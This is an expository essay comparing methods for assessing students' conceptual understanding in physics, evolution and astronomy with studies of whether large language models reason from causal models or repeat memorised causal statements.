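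Physics professors tend to think the questions are trivial until they see their own students' results. In regular high-school classes in Arizona, the average score rose from 27% before the course to 48% after it. Students in a regular Harvard course averaged 77% at the end, slightly below the 80% that Hestenes and colleagues treat as the threshold for Newtonian thinking. Students can evidently complete a physics course and still keep some of their earlier ideas about force.

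The inventory can still miss the reasons for an answer. Hestenes and colleagues interviewed 16 physics graduate students about buoyancy and judged that only two really understood it. A third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, which gives the size of the upward force on an object in a fluid, but did not know that the force comes from a difference in pressure. The chemistry students who wrote "hydrogen bonding" but could not say why molecules attract were likewise missing the mechanism.

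Researchers have checked whether students' errors fall into the patterns that the test's designers had in mind. Wells, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory*, analysed 4,509 tests taken before a course and 4,716 taken after it. They found nine groups of wrong options that the same students tended to choose together before the course, and 11 after it. Most of the groups matched a misconception on the designers' list. The rest came from sets of questions that shared an introduction, where one misreading can produce several related errors. The researchers had to modify their method because the original version, from a study of 143 Danish students, did not give the same results on the larger set.

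### The same explanation for different organisms

A student may choose the right option because something in the question's setting is familiar. The Assessment of COntextual Reasoning about Natural Selection (ACORNS) addresses this by changing the setting while keeping the required explanation the same. Students answer in their own words. Every question follows a template, according to Sbeglia and Nehm (2022) in *Measuring evolution learning*. One version asks how biologists would explain the evolution of a cactus species without spines from one with spines. The test-writer can swap in a different organism or trait, or ask about gaining the trait instead of losing it.

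Every good answer has the same core ideas. Individuals differ, parents pass on some of the differences, and individuals with certain traits survive and reproduce more than others. A student who understands this as a general process should be able to apply it to a cactus, a snail or a penguin. Sbeglia and Nehm therefore score consistency as well as content. They ask students one question about a plant that loses a trait and another about an animal that gains one. Students count as consistent only if both answers contain scientific ideas and neither contains a misconception, such as the claim that a trait appeared because the animal needed it.

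Many students explain evolution differently depending on the example. Research in several countries, including the United States, China and Germany, has found more misconceptions in answers about losing a trait than in answers about gaining one. Answers also vary with the organism. In *Students explain evolution by natural selection differently for humans versus nonhuman animals*, 160 biology students explained how humans and cheetahs had each gained a trait. Before a semester of teaching, 62% of the cheetah answers mentioned limited resources, compared with 24% of the human answers. Afterwards, the figures were 63% and 29%. Cheetah answers also contained more scientific ideas overall, although the teaching narrowed that gap a little.

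Part of the difference may come from what students associate with each animal. The scoring scheme counts food and predators as limited resources, and it is hard to explain why cheetahs run fast without mentioning hunting. A student could understand competition for food equally well in both cases but mention it in only one. The effect also depends on the subject. The same paper cites research in which changing the species in questions about photosynthesis did not affect students' answers.

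Counting ideas hides much of this variety. Czinczel, Furtak and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging patterns of understanding*, studied 1,662 ACORNS answers that upper-secondary students wrote at five points during a unit on evolution. The EvoGrader program marked each of its nine ideas as present or absent. That allows

$$2^9 = 512$$

possible patterns, and the students' answers showed 95 of them. The frequency of some patterns differed between questions about animals gaining a trait and plants losing one. Two answers with the same total can contain quite different ideas. One student might mention variation and heredity, and another competition and limited resources, and only the first would have said anything about where new traits come from. Czinczel and colleagues conclude that total scores miss crucial parts of what students think.

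The number of patterns may be only 95 because students combine ideas in a limited number of habitual ways, or because their answers are short. Only 130 of the 512 possible patterns contain three ideas or fewer, so a class that rarely mentioned more than three would show few of the other 382. The patterns also leave out links between ideas, which EvoGrader does not score.

Even so, written explanations seem to match what students say in conversation better than multiple-choice answers do. *Assessing Scientific Practices Using Machine-Learning Methods* compared both with interviews about evolution. Scores on the written explanations correlated at 0.63 with interview scores, against 0.35 for scores on a multiple-choice test.

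### Coherent theories or knowledge in pieces

Researchers disagree about what causes these patterns. Some think learners hold fairly coherent but wrong theories. Vosniadou and Brewer trace children's models of the earth to two assumptions, that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. A child who keeps both can accept a round earth only by putting it somewhere else, such as up in the sky. The psychologist Michelene Chi traces many misconceptions to a mistake about what kind of thing a concept is. A student who thinks of force as a substance, for instance, will expect a moving object to use it up. That one mistake would produce the same error on many different questions.

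Andrea diSessa, who studies learning, argues that untaught knowledge of physics consists mostly of separate pieces. He calls them phenomenological primitives, or p-prims, and describes them as small, general expectations that people draw from experience and rarely feel a need to explain. One is that being closer to a source makes its effect stronger, which is true of fires and loudspeakers. The same expectation may lead someone to say that summer is hot because the earth is closer to the sun. That person need not have a theory of the seasons, because the question may just have brought the expectation to mind.

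The main evidence that children hold coherent theories is that so many of them fitted one of a few models of the earth. Vosniadou's group got similar results in Greece, India and Samoa. Other researchers have had much less success in finding these models. *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle* (Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki, 2022) reviews studies in which children chose between pictures, models or ready-made answers. These children showed little sign of believing in flat or hollow earths. They either understood that the earth is a ball with people living all round it or had scattered bits of knowledge.

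In a partial replication, a team led by Frède gave French children the original drawing task and open questions. When the team sorted the answers by Vosniadou and Brewer's rules, they got similar results. But when they tested statistically whether the children's answers were coherent, they found no evidence of the mistaken models. The sorting rules may have created the appearance of order, because someone who looks for any of several patterns and allows an exception will find some matches by chance.

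*Modes of knowing and ways of reasoning in elementary astronomy*, from Vosniadou's side, responds to the failed replications with an experiment in which 72 children in Athens answered either open questions or questions with fixed options. Only the open questions reproduced the 1992 results, which the paper attributes to the two formats drawing on different kinds of knowledge. On this account, fixed options make children look more knowledgeable than they are, because a child may recognise "round like a ball" in a list without being able to reason from it.

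Open questions may instead make children look less knowledgeable than they are. Nobes and colleagues tested this by giving the children's questions to 44 astronomers and astronomy researchers in France. When asked where people live, more of them chose "only on the top of the earth" than "all around the earth". When asked what is below the earth, 17 said ground. Many accurately described the earth as a slightly flattened ball, but the scoring scheme treated this as unscientific. Even when the team used each participant's most scientific answers, only 18 of the 42 who completed the drawings counted as having the scientific model.

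The astronomers complained that words such as "edge" and "below" were ambiguous. Clearer wording also helped children in an earlier experiment, in which researchers asked six- and seven-year-olds to imagine looking at the earth from a spaceship before describing its shape. They averaged 3.25 scientific answers on four comparable questions, compared with 1.93 for children who heard the original wording and 2.48 for the astronomers.

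This is strong evidence that the original questions can misrepresent what a person knows, but weaker evidence that children have no models of their own. The 24 other astronomers all fell into the "mixed" category, and none was classed as believing in a flat, hollow or double earth. Ambiguous wording can therefore explain inconsistent answers more easily than it can explain Veronica's. The astronomers also filled in a form, whereas Veronica had an interviewer who asked what she meant by "inside". If an expert with a coherent model can get a mixed result, such a result does not show that a child's knowledge is fragmented.

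In mechanics, the evidence is also mixed. The groups of wrong answers that Wells and colleagues found mostly match known misconceptions, as one would expect if students held them as general beliefs. But wrong answers reflecting the belief that a moving object must have a force pushing it along fell into several groups. Similarly, *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* (2020) found that wrong answers on a second mechanics test tended to group by setting, with questions about pushing a sled in one group and force graphs in another. That looks more like knowledge in pieces. Wells and colleagues caution that their analysis can't decide between the theories, because the Force Concept Inventory was not designed to detect the effect of changing the setting.

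### What each side predicts when the surface changes

Vosniadou and Brewer accept that children usually build their models on the spot from beliefs they already hold, and diSessa also describes learners putting their answers together as they go. The two sides still differ most clearly on whether a learner's idea stays the same when a question looks different but calls for the same explanation.

Suppose 100 students answer two questions about impetus, one about a thrown ball and the other about a sliding puck. On each question, 50 of them choose the impetus option. That could come about in very different ways:

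| | Impetus on both | Impetus on one only | Impetus on neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each student applies one theory throughout | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Each question triggers the idea independently | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The class averages are identical, so a teacher could see the difference only by following individual students across questions. Real students are unlikely to match either row exactly. A student with a coherent theory may misread a question, and diSessa would not expect the triggers to be fully independent, because similar settings should bring the same pieces to mind. His view predicts that students will become less consistent as the settings become less alike, while a coherent theory predicts that they will stay consistent as long as they see that the theory applies.

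That last condition makes the coherent view harder to refute. The students who explained cheetahs and humans differently may have had separate pieces of knowledge about each, or a coherent theory in which humans are a special case. An interviewer could ask them whether natural selection works differently in humans. Students with a coherent theory should be able to defend the difference, while those with separate pieces of knowledge may not have noticed that their explanations differed.

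Consistent answers are also ambiguous. When students gave the same answers about photosynthesis for different species, they may have been applying a general model of how plants make food or reciting a memorised account. Changing the species cannot distinguish the two, because the memorised account fits every plant. A question that changes one of the causes, such as what would happen to a plant in bright light with no carbon dioxide, is more likely to distinguish them, provided the students have not already learned the answer.

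## The view that reliable causal answers are evidence of a causal model

People judge one another's understanding by what they say and predict. A teacher can't see the causal model in a student's head, but concludes that the student understands if the student explains a causal chain and correctly works out what would follow from a change to it. Some researchers think the same standard should apply to language models, so they take reliable answers to many kinds of causal question, including questions about interventions and counterfactuals, as evidence of a causal model. On this view, anyone who wants a stricter standard for machines has to justify it.

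The usual reason to doubt that a language model's correct answers are evidence of a causal model is that the answers may have been in its training data. That is a good reason to discount answers to some questions, but not all. A question about invented variables could be as new to a language model as Vosniadou and Brewer's question about the edge of the earth was to most children.

Training a language model only to predict text leaves open what it had to learn to give its answers, though people often cite this training as another reason to doubt that it has a causal model. A system that could predict the results section of any experiment, including new ones, would need to have learned a great deal about how experiments turn out.

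Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) take a more pragmatic version of this view in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*. They treat the difference between mastering a type of reasoning and simulating it as secondary to the capacity to solve problems.

### Early scores and familiar causes

Much of the early evidence came from *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023). One test used the Tübingen pairs, 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature. The task is to say which variable causes the other, so guessing would be right about half the time. OpenAI's GPT models reached up to 96%, according to *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced the finding. A later update of the survey *Deep Causal Learning* (2022) gives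 two more of the 2023 results: 92% on counterfactual questions, 20 percentage points above earlier methods, and 86% on identifying necessary and sufficient causes in described cases.

These scores were striking because the GPT models had no data and worked only from the names of the variables, much as a person would. Older methods infer causes from measurements, and with only two variables the measurements usually fit either direction equally well. But the names also make the result hard to interpret, because "altitude" and "temperature" appear together in many textbooks. *Causal Parrots* (2023) objects that high accuracy on these pairs does not imply any capacity for causal inference.

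Some of the people behind the early results now concede much of this. Amit Sharma, who worked on the 2023 paper, also co-wrote *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025). The team tested whether language models such as GPT-4 had memorised the causal graphs that researchers commonly use as benchmarks. They measured success by the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if most of the proposed items are correct and few correct ones are missing.

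A language model given only the names and variables of three small graphs identified every link correctly. It could have done this by reasoning, because anyone who sees "smoking" and "lung cancer" in a list can guess that an arrow runs from the first to the second. Reasoning is a less plausible explanation for identifying the variables from the graph's name alone, yet F1 scores on that task were 0.75 for a graph called Asia and 1.00 for one called Cancer. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports a similar result from an audit of newer systems, in which all five of the larger language models tested could name at least six of the seven variables in one benchmark graph.

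Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs that experts had published too recently to be in the language models' training data. One covers Alzheimer's disease, with 11 variables and 19 links. A method based on a language model scored 0.54 on it, compared with 0.93 on Asia. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because the five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any link that two of them supported. Combining the language model's graph with a statistical analysis of data raised the score to 0.67.

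Memorising a benchmark is different from knowing the subject. *DMCD* (2026) describes a system that combines statistics with a language model's reading of variable descriptions. The researchers replaced the variable names with neutral labels, reworded the descriptions and removed the dataset names, and the system still scored 0.79 on a set of environmental measurements. This suggests it was probably not reproducing a memorised graph. But the reworded descriptions kept their meaning, so the language model could still have used familiar facts about each pair of variables.

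### Reasoning from links stated in the question

In a cleaner test, Kasetty and colleagues removed the familiar subject. They gave language models descriptions of small causal graphs whose variables were named with random letters. For example, they might say that A causes B, B causes C, and someone has set B from outside, then ask whether A still changes C. It doesn't, because the intervention cuts the link from A to B. A language model got credit only if it also answered correctly about the same graph without the intervention.

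GPT-4-turbo, from 2023, scored between 93% and 100% across eight combinations of graph and intervention. LLaMA-2, an open model also from 2023, never scored above 69%. The researchers also tried variable names from the Tübingen pairs, so that some interventions cut links that exist in the real world. A system that only repeated familiar causal facts should do worse on these questions, because it would keep reporting links that the interventions had removed. The GPT models did about as well overall as they had with random letters.

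### Two causes of one effect

The most detailed comparison with people uses a graph called a collider, in which two independent causes have the same effect:

$$C_1 \rightarrow E \leftarrow C_2$$

In one of the researchers' stories, urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. If a society has high mobility, either cause might be responsible. Learning that the society is highly urban makes low interest in religion less likely, because urbanisation already accounts for the mobility. This is called explaining away, where evidence for one cause of a known effect lowers the probability of the other.

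The size of the drop depends on the strength of the causes. A common formula, the noisy-OR, gives the probability of the effect as

$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1 - m_1 C_1)\,(1 - m_2 C_2)\,(1 - b)$$

where each $C$ is 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the strengths of the two causes, and $b$ is the chance that something else produces the effect. Take both strengths as 0.8 and $b$ as 0.1. The probability of high mobility is then 10% with neither cause, 82% with one and 96.4% with both. If each cause is present in half of all societies, the probability of low interest in religion is:

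| What one knows about the society | Probability of low interest in religion |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% |
| It is highly urban | 50% |
| It has high mobility | 66% |
| It has high mobility and is highly urban | 54% |
| It has high mobility and is not highly urban | 89% |

The 54%, for example, is $0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82)$, the share of urban, high-mobility societies that also have low interest in religion.

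Someone with only a factor list would know that urbanisation and low interest in religion both go with high mobility. They might well guess that all three tend to occur together, so that finding one cause makes the other more likely. Under the causal graph, finding one cause makes the other less likely when mobility is known to be high, and doesn't change its probability when mobility is unknown. Psychologists call a departure from the second rule a Markov violation.

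People reason poorly about two causes of the same effect. In a 2017 experiment by Rehder and Waldmann, 48 undergraduates learned stories about sociology, economics or the weather, then answered 11 kinds of question with probabilities from 0 to 100. When they knew the effect had occurred, learning that one cause was present lowered their estimate of the other too little. They also treated the two causes as though one made the other more likely.

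In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to four language models. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro got the direction wrong, judging that one cause made the other more likely. Both models also violated the independence of the causes more than the students did. Claude came closest to treating the causes as independent, while GPT-4o erred slightly in the opposite direction.

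The stories did not state how strong the causes were, so no single number was correct. The researchers looked for the causal strengths and starting probabilities that best reproduced each participant's answers. The fitted causal models' predictions correlated with the answers at 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for Claude, compared with 0.78 for the students. By this measure, the answers of the two better language models were more consistent with a causal model than the students' answers were.

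The language models were also more influenced by the subject of the story than the students were. The fitted strengths of the two causes differed by 0.12 for the average student but by at least 0.45 for the language models. The experiment reversed some of the variables, so that some participants read that urbanisation lowers mobility, and the students' answers were much the same either way. The language models seem to have added what they already knew about economics, sociology and the weather to what the story told them.

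Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 language models. They used the same 11 questions under eight conditions, varying whether the variables had meaningful names or random strings of characters, whether the question included irrelevant text, and whether the model answered at once or reasoned step by step first.

Most of the language models explained away much more than the students, whose judgments differed by only about 10 percentage points depending on whether the other cause was present. In the worked example above, the difference is 35 points. Most of the models also treated the causes as independent when the effect was unknown.

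Irrelevant text, such as a sentence about interest rates or a run of dummy Latin, made many of the AI systems explain away less, violate independence more often, and give answers that fitted a single causal model less well, especially when the variables had random names. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers varied considerably across conditions when it answered immediately, but much less when it reasoned first.

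The conference version, *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, calls this last factor the "reasoning budget". The term mainly refers to the choice between an immediate answer and step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how performance would rise with each increase in computation.

The researchers also fitted a causal model to ten of a language model's answers and used it to predict the eleventh. With step-by-step reasoning, several language models were at least as predictable as the students. This test is much like Vosniadou and Brewer's check on whether one picture of the earth could account for all of a child's answers. Predictability of this kind is better evidence of an underlying model than a high score on separate questions.

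However, strong explaining away is not always good judgment. Suppose a reasoner believed that each cause always produces the effect and that nothing else does. If each cause is present half the time, as in the worked example, and the effect has occurred, that reasoner would put the chance of one cause at 100% when the other is absent and 50% when it is present. Most of the language models leaned toward this pattern, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to matching it. The students allowed more for causes the story hadn't mentioned, which is often sensible in real life. The instructions didn't say whether to consider such causes, so the two groups may have been answering slightly different questions. The study also has no human results for random names or irrelevant text.

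The larger limitation is that every question states the causal links. A language model that answers well can evidently combine those links and reason backwards from effects to causes, even when the names are meaningless. This is evidence that it can do more than repeat familiar sentences. But it doesn't show that the model has connected the links it learned in training, which it would need to do to answer the carbon-capture question without help.

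The same applies to neuron diagrams, which philosophers use to work out what counts as a cause. In a typical one, C triggers E while also blocking a backup, A, that would have triggered E instead. Most people say that C caused E, although E would have happened without it. Vervoort and Nikolaev described 25 such diagrams in words. GPT-4 found the right causes in 13, and GPT-3.5 in only one. In a slightly different version of the test in 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was fully right on 14 and partly right on nine, but OpenAI's o3-mini was fully right on only two. All the models did worse on the most complicated diagrams. The sample is small, and the researchers judged some answers by their own intuitions.

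### When good performance requires a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. This theorem bears on how many correct answers would be enough evidence of a causal model, if a few are weak evidence.

Their measure of performance is regret, the gap between how well the agent does on average and how well the best possible agent would do. If $\pi_\sigma$ is the agent's way of making decisions after a change $\sigma$, $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best way, and $U$ is the payoff, the agent must satisfy

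$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

for every change in the set, where $\delta$ is the largest regret allowed. The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. The set also includes random mixtures of these interventions.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. One of the paper's examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had some treatment. This doctor might have to decide whether to isolate new patients without seeing any test results. If isolating an infected patient does as much good as isolating an uninfected one does harm, the best policy is to isolate whenever the chance of infection is above one half.

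Now suppose that a known share $q$ of patients, chosen at random, were cured before they arrived. If the original chance of infection was $p$, it is now $p(1-q)$. A perfect doctor will stop isolating patients when this falls to one half. An observer who sees the doctor switch at $q = 0.375$ can calculate that

$$p = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.375} = 0.8$$

If the hospital then vaccinates everyone and the switch moves to $q = 1/6$, the chance of infection under vaccination must be 0.6. The observer has learned the effect of an intervention just by watching the doctor's choices, so the doctor must have had that information. Richens and Everitt show that, with enough such changes, an observer can recover the whole graph of causes leading to the payoff and its probabilities. If the agent is good but not perfect, the recovered model is approximate and may leave out weak links.

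Question answering meets some of the theorem's conditions but not the most demanding one:

| Condition | Does question answering meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| The decision does not affect the things that determine whether it is right | Usually. Answering a question about a patient does not change the patient. |
| The best decision depends on how the environment behaves | Yes, if the right answer differs from one situation to another. |
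| The agent does well after every local intervention on every variable, and every mixture of them | Not on the evidence of an ordinary benchmark, which covers only a few changes to each system. |

A language model might meet the last condition for some systems, but a high benchmark score can't establish that. A set of 1,000 questions on 1,000 topics would test only one change to each topic. To apply the theorem to global warming, a tester would have to vary fuel burning, carbon dioxide, trapped heat and everything else that affects the answer, separately and in combination. Richens and Everitt expect that doing well under a smaller range of changes still requires some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. They also say there is debate about how language models reach their high scores on causal benchmarks.

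A later theorem reinforces the importance of variety. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue goals with several steps in an environment they can fully observe. An observer can work out from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead to each result. If $P$ is the true probability, $n$ the number of steps in the longest goals and $\delta$ the failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error is at most

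$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an even chance and a failure rate of 10%, that is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501. But the researchers proved that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from agents that are good only at goals they can reach with their next action. Answering a single question is much more like a one-step goal than a long task, so this theorem gives little support for inferring a causal model from answers to questions. An AI agent that completes long tasks in a changing environment is a better candidate for that inference.

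Even then, the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a model. Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether the agent uses a model to plan. In principle, a huge table listing the right action for every goal would also meet the theorem's conditions. An agent can also sometimes know the results of its own actions without knowing how the parts of the environment affect one another at a given moment.

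The original proofs required good performance in every case, whereas benchmarks report average scores. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) narrowed this gap with a result similar to the 2025 theorem for agents that do well on average across a specified set of tasks, including agents that make some choices at random. The tasks still have to test the relevant distinctions, because an agent need not learn a difference that never affects its performance. Nayebi also proved that even a perfect record on these tasks would generally reveal only what the agent's actions bring about, and would not answer counterfactual questions about what another action would have done in the same case.

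## The view that language models repeat causal statements without a causal model

Some researchers think language models answer causal questions, such as the one about carbon capture, by repeating what people have already worked out and written down.

Matej Zečević and three colleagues made the best-known argument for this view in *Causal Parrots*. They asked whether Judea Pearl was right to call large AI models "castles in the air". If the models had no causal foundations, it was hard to explain why they answered some causal questions correctly.

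### Causal statements as data

The theorem about Pearl's levels seems to support his remark, since a language model learns only from a record of what people wrote. But Zečević and colleagues point out that this record already contains causal conclusions, which a language model can learn. For example, a scientist can measure altitude and temperature in many places and infer that altitude affects temperature. A language model can pick up the same conclusion from a Wikipedia article. It also learns which statements tend to go with questions about altitude and temperature, so it can answer them correctly without having inferred anything about mountains or air. Because people also write false things about causes, the same process would lead to some wrong answers.

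Repeating causal statements from text works as well as it does because the writers understood the causes they described. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes this point about scientific text, where the usual ways of describing causes follow real causal structure because scientists understand that structure. According to the forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, Pearl came to partly accept similar reasoning in the Amstat News interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023).

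### A model whose data are causal graphs

To make the loophole exact, Zečević and colleagues define a "meta" causal model. Ordinary observations of a meta model contain the answers to intervention questions about some other system. Their example starts from the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.79. National wealth probably explains both:

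chocolate ← wealth → laureates

Suppose that half of all countries are wealthy. Each wealthy country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of having many laureates. The other countries have neither. Then:

- Seeing: 50% of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates, against 17% of the rest.
- Doing: if every country had to eat a lot of chocolate, 25% would have many laureates, the same share as before.

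Someone with only the figures for chocolate and laureates could not tell whether a chocolate campaign would win more prizes. They could tell if they also read that rich countries both eat more chocolate and win more prizes, and that chocolate has no effect on prizes. That description gives the causal graph, including the missing arrow from chocolate to laureates. In the meta model the whole graph is the value of a variable, just as the amount of chocolate is in the original model. The reader can observe that value, see that there is no arrow, and correctly answer without an experiment that the intervention would leave the share at 25%.

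Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only by repeating causal facts from their training data. To prove this, they would have to find the relevant facts in the training data, show that repeating them is the best answer under the model's training objective, and show that models do give them as answers. They consider the first two steps close to impossible and tested only the third. This test provides weak support for the conjecture, because a system with a causal model would also give true causal facts as answers.

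Some of their results count against the conjecture. One set of 20 questions described chains such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", then asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have trained on an earlier version of these questions, though they call this speculative. They don't raise this doubt about 15 other questions, some of which used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 also got all of those right after seeing a few worked examples.

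GPT-4's training text is unlikely to have contained any facts about Quabs, though it probably contained the general rule that a cause can produce an effect through intermediate steps. But if applying a general rule to new variables counts as repeating a fact, then so does much of what people call reasoning.

In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher Pietsch (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that language models learn causal structure through training instead of just recombining statements. They process huge numbers of passages that are alike in some ways and different in others, and learn which differences affect what comes next. Pietsch compares this to an experimenter changing one circumstance at a time. The comparison is imperfect because an experimenter holds other conditions steady, whereas two passages usually differ in many ways at once. Differences in what people wrote also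 may not match differences in the world. Pietsch accepts that the learned structure represents the world only if developers choose suitable training text.

### Retrieving causal knowledge and deriving it

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides causal reasoning into two levels, separate from Pearl's three. At level 1, a model retrieves causal knowledge that it has stored or that the question supplies. At level 2, it derives causal knowledge, including knowledge that is new to it. Saying that smoking causes lung cancer needs only level 1. Working out what would happen if a city turned its railway stations into social hubs is more likely to need level 2. Chi and colleagues think language models can do only level 1.

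Chi and colleagues base part of their case on word order. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, but writers often mention an effect before its cause, as in "the school closed because of the rain". They argue that a model trained this way will confuse word order with the order of cause and effect, unless its training text describes the same relationship in many different wordings.

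*LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) offers some support for this view. It found that some language models became much worse at identifying causal relationships when the text mentioned the effect before the cause, especially if the text had no explicit causal words. But all the models tested predict text word by word, and only some had this problem, so predicting the next word doesn't make it inevitable.

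The rest of the case is a test called CausalProbe-2024. Chi and colleagues collected BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024, after the training data of the language models they studied had ended. GPT-3.5 turned the articles into multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, with a short background passage for each. The hard version included made-up causal claims among the wrong options. These are the percentages of correct answers, alongside scores on three earlier tests:

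| Test | Source material | LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 3 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPA | From before 2011 | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | From before 2020 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalNet | Written by ChatGPT | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe, easy | News from 2024 | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | News from 2024 | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

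The models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop on CausalProbe mainly to the newness of the material, but the table gives reasons to doubt this. The easy and hard versions use the same articles, yet scores differ by five to seven points, so the choice of wrong answer options clearly matters. Three of the four models also did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE.

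New articles may not contain new causal links. A report about a storm that closed a railway in February 2024 describes a new event, but the models' training data already included many reports of storms closing railways. A model could therefore answer correctly from level 1 knowledge. It could also answer incorrectly because GPT-3.5 wrote a poor question.

On a third version, where a question could have up to four right answers, the models often missed some of them. They rarely chose a false one, even though they had not seen the news before. All three versions cover only single pairs of cause and effect. Chi and colleagues deliberately left out chains with a step in between, so a high score would not show that a model can connect separate pieces of causal knowledge.

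### Whether it helps to have seen the text

If language models repeat causal statements, they should be more likely to answer questions correctly about causal relations that appear more often in their training text. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) found this pattern.

Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, looked instead at whether a model had seen a particular sentence at all. They took concluding sentences from medical abstracts. Half came from The Pile, a public collection of training text, and half from abstracts too recent for the models to have seen. Paraphrases brought the total to more than 18,000 sentences. Six of the seven small language models they tested had been trained on The Pile. The models had to classify each sentence as stating a direct cause, a hedged or conditional cause, a correlation,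 or no relationship.

Having seen the sentence made almost no difference to accuracy, which differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between the two halves for the models trained on The Pile. In a second task, the models chose between an original sentence and paraphrases of it, and picked the original 24.8% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

This is at most weak evidence against the parrot view, because the six models also scored between 17.5% and 25.1% on the first task, where guessing would again give 25%. A model that guesses every answer will do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar questions, whatever it has memorized. The seventh model, Qwen, scored only 32.8%, though its confidence was usually above 95%.

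Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models lack a structured representation of causes, and that more examples would not fix this. They concede that the models may have learned causal patterns but failed to apply them. The task mostly tested whether models understand how scientists word their claims, such as whether "may influence" signals a cause, so a system could fail it and still know what causes what.

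The two studies are compatible. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models reliably memorise text only after 100 or more repetitions. Many of the medical sentences may have appeared only once, while some causal relations appear in thousands of documents. Frequency probably helps models recall individual links, as it helps people, but this doesn't show whether the links are connected.

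### The argument from child development

Another argument starts from how children learn about causes. Akiba (2026), in *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs*, argues that a learner with genuine causal understanding can handle unfamiliar materials and relies on how variables depend on one another rather than on what their names suggest. An earlier paper, quoted in Mensa's *Kids outsmart leading artificial intelligence models in a simple creativity test*, called AI models "imitation engines" and compared their ability to discover new tools and unfamiliar causal structures with that of children.

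In the chocolate example, countries that eat a lot of chocolate are more likely overall to have many laureates. Among wealthy countries, chocolate makes no difference, because half of those that eat a lot of it have many laureates and so do half of those that don't. A learner who relies on how the variables are related can reject chocolate as a cause even if they are called X7 and Q2, while one who relies on their names may reject it only because the idea sounds silly.

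In a small pilot, Akiba gave a language model the same numbers twice, once with meaningful names and once with codes. With meaningful names, the model reliably chose the correct causal structure. With codes, it often chose the wrong one or changed its answer, though its explanations still sounded coherent. The errors were clearest where the model had to ignore a misleading overall association. Because the numbers were identical, the model must have relied partly on the names. The pilot used only one model, but Yu and Zhou, among others, have tried removing familiar names on a larger scale.

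A test of understanding can reasonably use novel questions, as Vosniadou and Brewer did when they asked about the edge of the earth. But people's understanding also depends on familiar material. The biology students who gave more scientific explanations for cheetahs than for humans would fail a strict version of Akiba's test, yet few teachers would conclude that they didn't understand evolution at all.

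### Students who learn from books

Zečević and colleagues deny that language models are causal, partly because the models learn from text rather than physical measurements. That reasoning would also rule out a great deal of human causal knowledge. The students who wrote essays about global warming worked from documents, not measurements, and still got credit for connecting what they read.

Zečević and colleagues partly accept this. They note that people, too, usually just recall that it is colder at higher altitudes, and that the difference between knowing and understanding is also unresolved for humans.

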